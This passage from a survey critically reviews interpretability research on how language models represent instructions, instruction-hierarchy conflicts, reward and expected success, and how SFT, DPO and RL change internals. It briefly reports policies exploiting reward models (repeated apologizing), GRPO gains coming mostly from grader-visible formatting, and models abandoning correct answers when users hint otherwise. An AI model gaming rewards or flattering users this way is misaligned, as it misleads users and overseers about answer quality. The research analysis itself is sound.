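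Patching two layers together often helped by more than the sum of their separate effects. When a 1-billion-parameter model had to say whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 together had a large effect, but patching either alone had a much smaller one. Part of this could come from the measure, the reciprocal of the answer's rank, which rises by 0.9 when the answer moves from tenth to first place but by only 0.09 when it moves from hundredth to tenth. But the same pattern appeared in the model's raw scores for the answer, so the measure is unlikely to explain all of it.

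Experiments that change one layer at a time can therefore make an important part of the network look irrelevant. This may help explain why He and colleagues found that no single feature was enough, though they combined features within one layer.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues collected 200 rewordings of each instruction for the paired tasks to check that the vectors didn't depend on a particular wording. A linear probe identified the task with more than 98% accuracy in both the base and trained models, so base models already distinguish between instructions for different tasks. Some rewordings may share words that give away the task, but the patching results show that the activations also affect the answer.

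To study how the model uses these vectors, the researchers then traced how information moved through attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They kept only the paths that ranked the correct answer in the top 100. The two adjective tasks used nearly the same heads in the early layers but different ones in later layers. They conclude that the vector selects the circuit (a group of connected components) that carries out the task.

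According to the researchers, base models can form instruction vectors but need instruction tuning before the vectors can select circuits. The evidence that they need tuning is indirect. The influential layers differed between the base and tuned models. For the antonym task, they were mostly the first two layers in the base model, while the last two were prominent after SFT and DPO. But the researchers didn't switch off the supposed circuits to see whether the tuned models then failed. They traced paths only in the 1-billion-parameter models and followed only the tokens that received the most attention. The SFT and DPO checkpoints also looked similar, so there is little sign that training on preferences added anything beyond what imitation had.

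One of their exceptions is the flying task, whose instruction has two sentences. The first asks whether the animal can fly, and the second asks for "yes" or "no". More of the useful paths came from the full stop after the first sentence than from the one at the end. The first sentence is already a complete instruction, so the model seems to have formed an instruction vector from it before reaching the second.

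This kind of research mostly examines activations. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that it rarely identifies which weights produce the control over behavior. *MulDimIF* (2025) hints at which weights matter, reporting that those in the attention modules changed the most during reinforcement learning with GRPO on instructions with several constraints. The changes were spread fairly evenly across layers, but their size doesn't show what they did.

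### When two instructions conflict

In a deployed product, the developer usually writes a system message and the user writes a separate message. The system message is supposed to take priority, but the model receives both as text in the same prompt. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the model's task into three stages: identifying the instructions, working out which ones apply, and writing a response that follows them. A model that obeys the wrong instruction could have failed at any stage.

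In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked in models' activations for signs of the choice between conflicting instructions. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose, and put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. They also swapped the two, so that each instruction was tested in both positions. A program checked which instruction the model followed.

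All eight models tested followed a single instruction at least 94% of the time. When two instructions conflicted, the models followed the one in the system message between 10% and 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the lowest rate, and was 29 percentage points less likely to follow an instruction when it was in the system message than when both instructions were in the user's message.

A probe on Llama's activations at the end of the prompt predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also built the kind of control that Heo and colleagues' study lacked, a simple classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, how the prompt presented them, and which side had which instruction. It reached 80% accuracy. With shuffled labels, the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

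The 17-point gap probably overstates how much the activations reveal beyond the wording. Suppose a model writes JSON whenever anyone asks for it. Whose instruction it follows then depends on who asked for JSON, so predicting the outcome requires combining the pair of instructions with their sources. The classifier used here added up a separate effect for each factor, so it couldn't represent such combinations. A classifier that represented them might have come closer to 97%.

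The probes reached 95% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 75% for the simple classifier. On gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, they reached 93%, compared with 77%. But Qwen's best result came from the last token of the response, after the model had already shown its choice, while the result for gpt-oss-20b came from the first token the model generated. On these two models, probes trained on one category of instruction averaged only 50% and 56% on other categories, another sign that the signal isn't general.

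Balp-Straffon and colleagues next tried to change Llama's choice on four of the conflicts. They trained a separate probe for each conflict, averaged the four probe directions, and added the average at layer 12. The share of usable responses that followed the system message rose from 13% to 53%. At a lower strength, the average direction reached 40%, while the individual directions reached 11% to 26%.

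The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the figure only to 16% and caused refusals and repetition. Different methods of fitting a probe had found directions almost at right angles that all predicted the outcome well. High accuracy therefore doesn't identify the direction the model acts on.

The steering effect was absent in two of the eight arrangements of instructions. In one response that should have used the present tense, the steered model switched to the future tense, which the checking program counted as a success. In another, it began with the required "Hello" but then wrote that it couldn't engage in conversation. The figures exclude responses that the researchers' rules marked as broken. This avoids counting nonsense as compliance but also hides some of the damage from steering.

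These results show that a model's activations can indicate whether it will follow the system message or the user, and that changing those activations can sometimes reverse the choice. They don't show that Llama recognized the system message's authority and then disregarded it, because the probe predicted the outcome of the conflict, and that outcome could depend on how easy or familiar each instruction was.

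Preference training can change which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) used DPO on 9,544 pairs of conflicting instructions, where the preferred response followed the higher-priority instruction. In one comparison, resistance to lower-priority instructions was 18.0 percentage points higher for Qwen3.5-9B and 10.5 points higher for Gemma4-12B-it. The study measured behavior, so it does not show whether the models came to represent priority differently or learned to act on a distinction that their activations already contained.

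## Whether models represent the quality of their answers

A model can represent an instruction without representing how good its answer is. A reward model outputs a score, so its activations must contain at least that score. A policy outputs only token probabilities, and it can earn high rewards by making good tokens likely without internally estimating the quality of what it has written.

### Four meanings of quality

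Researchers who probe for "quality", "reward" or "value" may be measuring any of four things. Correctness is whether a finished answer is right. Expected success is the chance that a particular policy will get the answer right, which researchers can estimate before the policy starts writing. The reward model's score is the output of one trained model and reflects that model's biases. Human preference is which of two responses people choose.

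Suppose a policy names the capital of Australia correctly 90% of the time. When a user asks for it, the policy writes, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Canberra." This answer is correct. The policy's expected success before it answered was 0.9, and that would still have been the case if it had then answered "Sydney". A reward model might score the hedged answer below a confident "Sydney", since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized expressions of doubt. People who know the capital would choose Canberra, but people who don't might choose the more confident answer.

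On most prompts the four agree, so a probe trained on one of them will often predict the others fairly well. The four also tend to correlate with properties other than quality, such as length, fluency and the difficulty of the question. As with probes for instructions, a simple control or examples where these properties don't vary together can show what a probe has detected.

### Inside reward models

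A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final activations, so a probe with the same weights would recover it exactly. More informative questions are whether the activations contain separate judgments that the score combines, and which parts of the network produce the score.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested for six properties with the benchmark MRMBench. They froze each reward model, recorded its activations at the end of each response, and trained a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 rated responses to predict one property at a time. The table shows accuracy on new responses when each property had two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless". The reward model, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, started from the chat model in the middle column.

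| Property | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 |
| Average | 75.2 | 79.6 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their activations. But most of the information was already available in the chat model, which had been through DPO, and only harmlessness improved by more than five points. The paper also describes its chat-model baselines as having been trained as reward models. If that is right, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward training.

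Some of the classifiers probably always chose the more common label, which would give different models identical scores. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and two, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, scored 54.5% on harmlessness, while the baseline Gemma 2 2B reached 68.7%. Training on preferences therefore doesn't guarantee that a simple classifier can read every property people care about.

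Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models of their own and used each for PPO. Classifier accuracy and policy quality had a correlation above 0.8 for every property. However, the reward models differed in size and in the number of training comparisons, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000. More data could have improved both the classifiers and the policies without one explaining the other.

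Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the activations contain something useful beyond the score. They grouped a reward model's activations for rated responses into clusters. During PPO, they then discarded any response whose activations were far from every cluster, because they expected its score to be less reliable. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons. Ordinary PPO won 57.3%, and PPO with the same number of responses discarded at random won 54.3%. Each win rate comes from a single training run. The results are consistent with those for GraphAE, in which a reward model's activations helped to correct noisy scores.

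### Where the score forms

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied how the score develops from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total of activations, and the score is a weighted sum of the final total. Apart from a normalization step at the end, the score therefore splits exactly into one contribution from each part of the network:

score = w · (initial activations + every layer's contribution) + b

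Here w is the weights that produce the score and b is a constant. Nadaf applied these weights to the running total after every layer, for about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. He recorded where in the network the gap between the two responses' scores first reached half its final size. In a 32-layer Skywork reward model, this happened 90% to 93% of the way through, depending on the type of pair. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives, it happened 64% to 78% of the way through, with wide variation between pairs.

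Although the gap in Skywork appears late, its earlier layers could still encode which response is better, using other directions that the last few layers convert into the score.

The parts that contribute most to the score aren't necessarily the ones that determine it. Nadaf tested this by patching one part at a time between the two responses and measuring how much the score changed. The rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of patching it averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean the same order. A part can contribute little directly but change what later layers do, and other parts can compensate when a researcher replaces one of them. So even in a model built to output a score, researchers can't identify what produces the score just by finding activations that line up with it.

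### Probing a policy for the reward that trained it

A policy does not output a score to check against. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained their own policies and tried to recover the feedback from the policies' activations.

In the main experiment, three small language models with 70 to 160 million parameters learned through PPO to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated for sentiment from −4 to +4. A program added up the ratings of the words in the text, divided the total by 5, and limited the result to between −10 and 10. PPO received one number for the whole text, but the researchers, unlike those using an ordinary reward model, knew how much each word had contributed. They could therefore compare a probe's prediction for a word with its actual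 rating.

They trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers whose weights had changed most during PPO, then trained the probe on the autoencoders' outputs. To create labels for the probe, they wrote sets of three texts that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The label for "great" was the distance between its activations and those for "okay", and the label for "awful" was the negative of its distance from "okay".

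Distances are never negative, so the researchers added the minus sign to the label of the word they already knew was unfavorable. If "great" were 5 units from "okay" and "awful" were 7, the labels would be +5 and −7. The probe learned to separate words that the researchers had already sorted into good and bad. Only the sizes, 5 and 7, came from the model, and a large distance could mean only that a word was unusual in that sentence.

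The table compares the probes' predictions with the VADER ratings.

| Model | Rank correlation | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Probe with random weights | −0.037 | | |

Only the correlation for Pythia-160m, 0.093, was statistically significant. Marks and colleagues call it high, but it means that the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. GPT-Neo's probe rated "precious" −0.81, although the word's true rating was 2.7.

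The signs were usually right, as expected from how the labels were made, but this is hard to reconcile with such low correlations. If the words were split about evenly between positive and negative, getting this many signs right would by itself produce a correlation of around 0.3 or more. The researchers also ranked the negative words alone, which is a fairer test of whether the size of the prediction is informative. Those correlations were between 0.02 and 0.104, and none reached the usual threshold for significance.

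The control in the last row is an untrained probe. It shows, as expected, that random weights don't recover word ratings, but it doesn't rule out that the base models already encoded sentiment before PPO. They very likely did, because a model that distinguishes praise from criticism can predict the next word of a film review much more easily. The researchers didn't test this by training the same probe on the base models.

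Marks and colleagues made one informal comparison with a base model, using a version of Pythia-70m trained on the scores of a sentiment classifier. GPT-4 described 50 autoencoder features from each model. For the sentiment-trained model, 21 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 for the base model. They warn that all the sample text came from film reviews, so GPT-4 could have described a general feature for criticism as one for film criticism.

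The researchers also tested whether some features affected what the policies wrote, by setting to zero those that GPT-4 had picked out as related to the training task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m, but stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo. The features may therefore have had a small influence on two of the three models. Without a matching test on other features, though, it's unclear how much of the drop came from damaging the models in general.

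The probes were more accurate for words that the policy wrote more often. This fits the idea that the policies learned from the reward, because a policy gets feedback only on words it writes. But language models tend to represent common words better than rare ones even without a reward.

### What near-perfect accuracy shows

In a second set of experiments, Marks and colleagues used DPO to train the same three models and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained one version of each model on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, and another on a dataset in which the preferred answer was the more toxic one. They then had Llama 3 8B rewrite other texts to be better, neutral or worse, and tested whether probes could distinguish the better rewrites from the worse ones.

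The probes were right 99.9% to 100% of the time for the helpful models and 99.8% to 99.9% for the toxic ones, where the researchers had swapped the labels to match the training. This shows that the models' activations distinguish toxic text from harmless text, which isn't surprising, but it doesn't show which kind the training had taught the models to prefer. The researchers take the accuracy as evidence that the probes learned the feedback. But a probe that detected only whether a text was toxic would do as well on both sets of models, despite their opposite preferences, because a classifier can attach the label "rewarded" to either kind of text.

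### Similar activations, similar scores

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, looked for signs of preference in a larger policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta trained with SFT, PPO and DPO. They ran the model over 100 preferred and 100 rejected responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, averaged its activations over each prompt and response, and measured the similarity of every pair of averages.

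Two responses with the same label had more similar activations than two with different labels, and the gap grew in deeper layers. In layer 30, responses with more similar activations also received closer scores from a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues conclude that the deep layers capture human preferences.

The correlation is consistent with the model representing response quality, but it could have simpler explanations. Preferred responses may be longer, better formatted or more fluent, and activations reflect all of these. The experiment didn't control for length or include a comparison with the base model. UltraFeedback's preferences also come from GPT-4, so at best the activations track what an AI judge prefers. And since the model was processing responses from a dataset, the result doesn't show whether it represents the quality of its own answers.

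Another of their comparisons used responses for which the reward model's score and human judgment should disagree. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers sorted the policy's responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. In one example of exploitation, a reward model had come to give high scores to apologies, and the policy kept apologizing. The average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses, 0.75 among the normal ones and only 0.45 between the two groups. The activations therefore contained information that could help detect exploiting responses. But responses that exploit the same weakness often share wording, so the model could separate them without representing that anything was wrong.

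Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, feeds the policy's last-layer activations into the reward model and updates a small part of the reward model during training. With leave-one-out advantages, R2M raised Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.4 to 34.5. Updating the reward model's last layer without the policy's activations gave 31.0, and replacing the activations with random noise gave 25.4.

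The activations clearly helped, but R2M also gives the reward model more weights to adjust. Any capable language model's activations might have worked just as well, since they all contain a lot of information about the text. Running R2M with a frozen base model's activations would show whether the policy's own activations help more.

### Estimating success from the question

A probe on activations from before the answer begins can only detect expected success, not the quality of the answer, because the answer doesn't exist yet. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes of this kind on mathematics and programming problems in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They also trained two simple predictors that used only the text of the question, one based on which words it contained and one on its length.

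The table gives their mathematics results, averaged over three benchmarks. The scores use the same scale as in Heo and colleagues' study, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Qwen models answered each problem once. OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b answered each problem five times, and its most common answer was used.

| Model | Problems solved | Probe | Words in the question | Length of the question |
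|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe beat both text-only predictors in every row except Qwen2.5-1.5B's, where question length worked better. This is stronger evidence than Heo and colleagues had for instruction-following, where the type of instruction alone was a slightly better predictor than the probe. But one of the three benchmarks has only 30 problems, so small differences in the table may be noise.

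Alibaba trained the two Qwen2.5-Math models with SFT and then GRPO, using a reward that combined a reward model's score with a check of the final answer. The models behind these results therefore had some training on a learned reward, though that reward targeted correct mathematics rather than user preferences.

The probe might be detecting how hard a problem is in general, not how likely this model is to solve it. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted these ratings much better than they predicted the model's own success rate. For gpt-oss-20b at high effort, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the difficulty ratings and 0.40 with the model's success rate, compared with 0.74 and 0.25 for the predictor based on words.

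Even so, the success probes predicted gpt-oss-20b's failures better than the students' ratings did, so they captured something more specific than difficulty for humans. A stricter test would train a probe on a different model's activations to predict gpt-oss-20b's failures. If that probe did just as well, the information would be about the problem rather than about gpt-oss-20b.

Predictions got worse as the model reasoned for longer, even though it solved more problems. A long solution gives the model more chances to make mistakes and correct them, so the outcome may depend less on anything present at the start. A small neural network made up part of the drop, scoring 0.76 at high effort where the linear probe scored 0.64. This suggests that some of the information was still there but that a linear probe couldn't read it.

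The researchers used the probes to send each problem to one of several models, balancing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at about 70% lower cost. However, none of the experiments changed the activations to test whether a model uses the information the probes read.

### "Value neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, intervened on activations. They worked mainly with SimpleRL-Zoo models, which other researchers had made by training Qwen 2.5 base models with RLVR on mathematics. The "reward" in the title therefore means correctness, and they looked for a representation of expected success.

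Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the final result from one layer's activations, much as PPO trains a critic. They then removed its inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. Predictions made before the answer began stayed about as accurate with less than 1% of the inputs left. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, by analogy with brain cells that respond to the value of a choice. Each is one number in the list of activations passed between layers, so "neuron" is a loose term.

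The predictions were only moderately accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.60 for a linear probe on all the activations. The 0.67 uses whichever number of inputs worked best, which favors the method. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better on both benchmarks. At the end of an answer, where the probe can detect correctness itself, scores were mostly above 0.8.

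Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time reduced accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers. In layer 5, it reduced accuracy to 1.2%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. The researchers also trained a second probe to predict the next token, and zeroing the neurons it relied on most had no harmful effect.

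Xu and colleagues then tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on grade-school mathematics and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

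Another possible explanation is that damaging the neurons makes each token slightly less reliable. This would hurt mathematics much more than factual recall, because a factual answer may take only a few words, while a mathematical solution can run to hundreds of tokens, any of which can go wrong. It also isn't obvious why losing only its estimate of success would leave a model almost unable to solve problems. The size of the drop suggests that the neurons do something more basic, whether or not they also carry information about success.

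Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and raise two concerns. A probe trained on a different sample of answers might select different neurons, and the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. Language models often have a few such neurons, and zeroing them can disrupt the whole network regardless of what they represent. A probe may also select them because their large activations have more effect on its output.

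They partly addressed the second concern by zeroing four other kinds of neurons already known to be important or to have extreme values. Zeroing the most damaging kind lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons. But they ran this comparison only in layer 2, and they leave the overlap with large activations to future work. They also found that probes trained on different datasets selected many of the same neurons. This suggests that the selection is stable, but neurons with large activations would probably also appear in every dataset.

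### Following progress through a solution

Xu and colleagues also looked for signals of progress, which they named dopamine neurons after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. They estimated the chance of success after each paragraph of a solution by sampling many continuations. They then used a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changed that chance, based on the activations during the paragraph. This change is similar to the temporal-difference error that PPO calculates from its critic's predictions.

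The researchers kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. On these, the probe's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.281 with the estimated changes. The correlation fell to 0.152 when they included changes as small as 0.1. PPO's critics did no better than chance at a similar task, but their tests also included smaller changes, so the results aren't directly comparable.

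The probe was still useful for choosing between next steps. At each paragraph, three models each wrote four candidates and continued from the one that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% when the model estimated whether each candidate was correct. The probe came from the layer that worked best, so part of this gain may be due to choosing that layer.

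To test whether the two kinds of neurons are connected, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers and watched one dopamine neuron. Its peaks and troughs moved, whereas zeroing 20% of neurons at random changed them little. This is weak evidence for a connected system, because if the value neurons matter to the network in general, zeroing a fifth of all neurons, starting with those, would disrupt almost anything in later layers.

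### The evidence on instructions

Only one of Xu and colleagues' experiments concerned explicit instructions. They trained a probe to predict whether Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo would pass the checks in IFEval, and the probe was again about as accurate with a small fraction of the neurons as with all of them. But they didn't test whether zeroing those neurons made the model worse at following instructions. They also didn't compare the probe with a predictor that knew only the type of instruction.

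The model in that experiment had learned from checked mathematics answers, not from preferences. Xu and colleagues did find value neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini, whose developers used preference training, but they identified these neurons only by predicting success on mathematics and science questions. They acknowledge that their method needs a clear reward for each answer and that they haven't tested it on open-ended writing. No program can check whether a cover letter or a piece of advice succeeded, so researchers would have to train a probe for such answers on a reward model's scores or people's choices.

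## Whether training creates these representations or adjusts existing ones

Xu and colleagues found value neurons in models trained with RLVR. These neurons could have come from that training or could already have existed in the base models.

### The comparison that would show the difference

To tell whether training creates a representation or adjusts an existing one, researchers need the base model, the model after SFT and the model after reinforcement learning, all from the same training run. They have to measure the representation in the same way in each model, then change the model's activations and see whether its answers change. The table shows how they might interpret the results for a "no commentary" direction.

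| A probe first detects the ban in | Steering first removes commentary in | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | Pretraining created the direction, and later training may have strengthened it |
| Base model | Reinforcement-learning checkpoint | Reinforcement learning connected existing information to the answer |
| SFT checkpoint | SFT checkpoint | SFT created the direction |
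| Reinforcement-learning checkpoint | Reinforcement-learning checkpoint | Reinforcement learning created the direction |

Comparisons between checkpoints can be misleading. A probe trained on the final model may fail on the base model because the same information lies in a different direction there, so researchers should also train a new probe on each checkpoint. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint have a similar problem, because feature 2,026 in one may be unrelated to feature 2,026 in another. A base model that can't handle the chat format will also appear to lack abilities that it shows in plain text.

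Whether a representation is new is also a matter of degree, because training can change which text activates a direction and how strongly, as well as how later layers respond. Training could therefore produce a new behavior by connecting two representations the model already had.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations pooled from the starting model and all its later checkpoints. This solved the numbering problem because each feature refers to the same direction throughout training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics for 600 steps. A response earned a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared inside an answer tag or a box.

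For each feature, they subtracted its average activation in the starting model from its average at the end of training. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. The features that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps. Those that became less active responded more to the objects and units in the problem, or to connecting phrases. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 training steps.

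The researchers scored each response in two ways to separate better reasoning from better formatting. Strict accuracy, like the reward, required a correct answer in the right format, while lenient accuracy ignored the format. They then added the strengthened features' directions to the starting model at layer 27.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Share of responses with the wrapper |
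|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After GRPO | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

GRPO more than tripled strict accuracy but barely changed lenient accuracy, so most of the gain came from putting answers where the grader could detect them. Steering at the best strength did slightly better than training. According to the abstract, steering recovered around 80% of the gain, but the figures in the table give 114%.

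This is good evidence that the strengthened features can produce the formatting, but weaker evidence about how the model decides to use it. This is because directions added so close to the output can make an answer tag more likely almost directly, much as He and colleagues' late-layer steering may have done for words such as "French".

Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy was 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the starting model. The wrapper appeared in 98% of responses, up from 11%.

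Du and colleagues also identified a small set of features that seem to matter for arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model lowered its accuracy on grade-school problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the starting model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from training. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the starting model. Training seems to have changed how the network sustains a computation, and adding a fixed direction can't reproduce that change.

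### Problems the model could already solve

The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning had created entirely new abilities. They found 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the version of the model that had not had reinforcement learning. Of these answers, 23.5% were correct, and every problem had at least one correct answer.

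Reinforcement learning had therefore made existing solutions more likely, at least on these problems. But selecting problems that changed from wrong to right favors this result, because the model could often nearly solve such problems already.

Worked examples in the prompt gave more mixed results. On grade-school problems, they raised a model's accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748 without any training, almost all of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised it to 0.760. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised accuracy from 0.360 to 0.452, only about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, which raised it to 0.614.

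### What the dictionary could miss

The main experiment started with a model that Alibaba had already trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO, so the experiment can't show which representations those earlier stages created.

The autoencoder also left 52% of the variation in the starting model's activations and 54% in the final model's unexplained, and a new feature could be in the part it missed. The main measurements came from the last token of the prompt, so they could also miss a feature that appears only while the model is writing. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features, in a setting where the features are known in advance, but they report no result.

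*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding that changes are limited. The researchers fitted a simple geometric shape to each concept's activations and tracked it during training. RLVR tightened the shapes of a few concepts at particular layers but left most shapes nearly unchanged. However, three of Du's four-person team also worked on *Capsule Lens*, so it isn't independent confirmation.

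### SFT and reinforcement learning from the same base

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) started from two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained them on mathematics. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train one copy of each model to imitate a teacher model's full solutions. They trained another copy on the same problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers.

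The researchers compared the models with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations of several models. A feature can have a different size in each model, which gives a measure of how specific it is:

specificity = size in trained model / (size in base model + size in trained model)

A feature that is the same size in both models scores 0.5. A feature with a size of 0.9 in the trained model and 0.1 in the base model scores 0.9, so it belongs mostly to the trained model.

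Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many features above 0.8, including some close to 1, while reinforcement learning produced very few. SFT also left some base-model features with almost no role in the trained model. A joint crosscoder for the base, SFT and reinforcement-learning models showed the same contrast. Shi and colleagues report similar patterns for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

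The cause may be the training text rather than the training method. SFT used solutions that another model had written, so it had to make unfamiliar wording more likely, while reinforcement learning used the policy's own responses. Training a third model to imitate its own correct responses would show whether the text or the method matters.

Shi and colleagues also report that the most specific features appeared early in SFT and then persisted, while those in reinforcement learning kept changing until late in training. This finding is less secure because it compares features across separately trained crosscoders, and the researchers warn that feature numbers don't match between crosscoders. Also, if reinforcement learning creates few specific features, a list of the top 50 will include many that are barely specific, and their order could change easily.

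### Features behind success on other tasks

The reinforcement-learning models also improved on some tasks outside mathematics. To explain this, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the trained model on all five question-answering benchmarks, and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one.

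Setting these features to zero made the trained models miss 14% to 46% of the questions. Raising them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 55.6%. The researchers conclude that the base models already had the relevant knowledge but didn't activate it.

These effects may be less specific than they look, because on the chosen questions the trained model starts with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong. Almost any disturbance would therefore lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. On four-option questions, switching at random to one of the other three options would correct about a third of the base model's answers. That could explain the smaller gains, but it is unlikely to explain the 55.6% on science questions.

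Some of the improvement on other tasks may also come from learning how to answer. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing would give on its five-option questions, and reinforcement learning raised this to 50.5%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training and 76.1% after.

### Stronger connections after PPO and GRPO

The studies by Du and Shi examine training on sampled responses. DPO uses a mostly fixed set of responses, so it may change a model's internals differently. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after training on mathematics or, in one case, mathematics and code.

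They estimated the importance of each connection between parts of the network from how much removing it would change the model's ability to predict its own text. They averaged these estimates to measure activation intensity. On grade-school problems, with the longest stretch of text they tested, activation intensity rose by 13% after GRPO in DeepSeekMath and by 20% after PPO in a Mistral model, but fell by 1% after DPO in a Qwen2.5 model. Importance became less concentrated in a few connections after all three methods.

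Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to sampling. PPO and GRPO expose the policy to many new responses, which may strengthen connections that SFT rarely used, while DPO learns from fewer and often older ones. This explanation is plausible, but the study has only one DPO model, which started from a different checkpoint than the PPO and GRPO models. The PPO run also rewarded individual steps of a solution rather than whole responses.

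The connections that became stronger may have existed before this training. These results fit the view that training on sampled responses adjusts existing parts of the network, but they don't show what those parts represent.

### A bias that existed before alignment

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) comes closer to the comparison this question requires, because it follows one behavior through several stages and changes the models' internals. It studies models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B." Preference training is an obvious possible cause, since reward models often favor agreement with the user.

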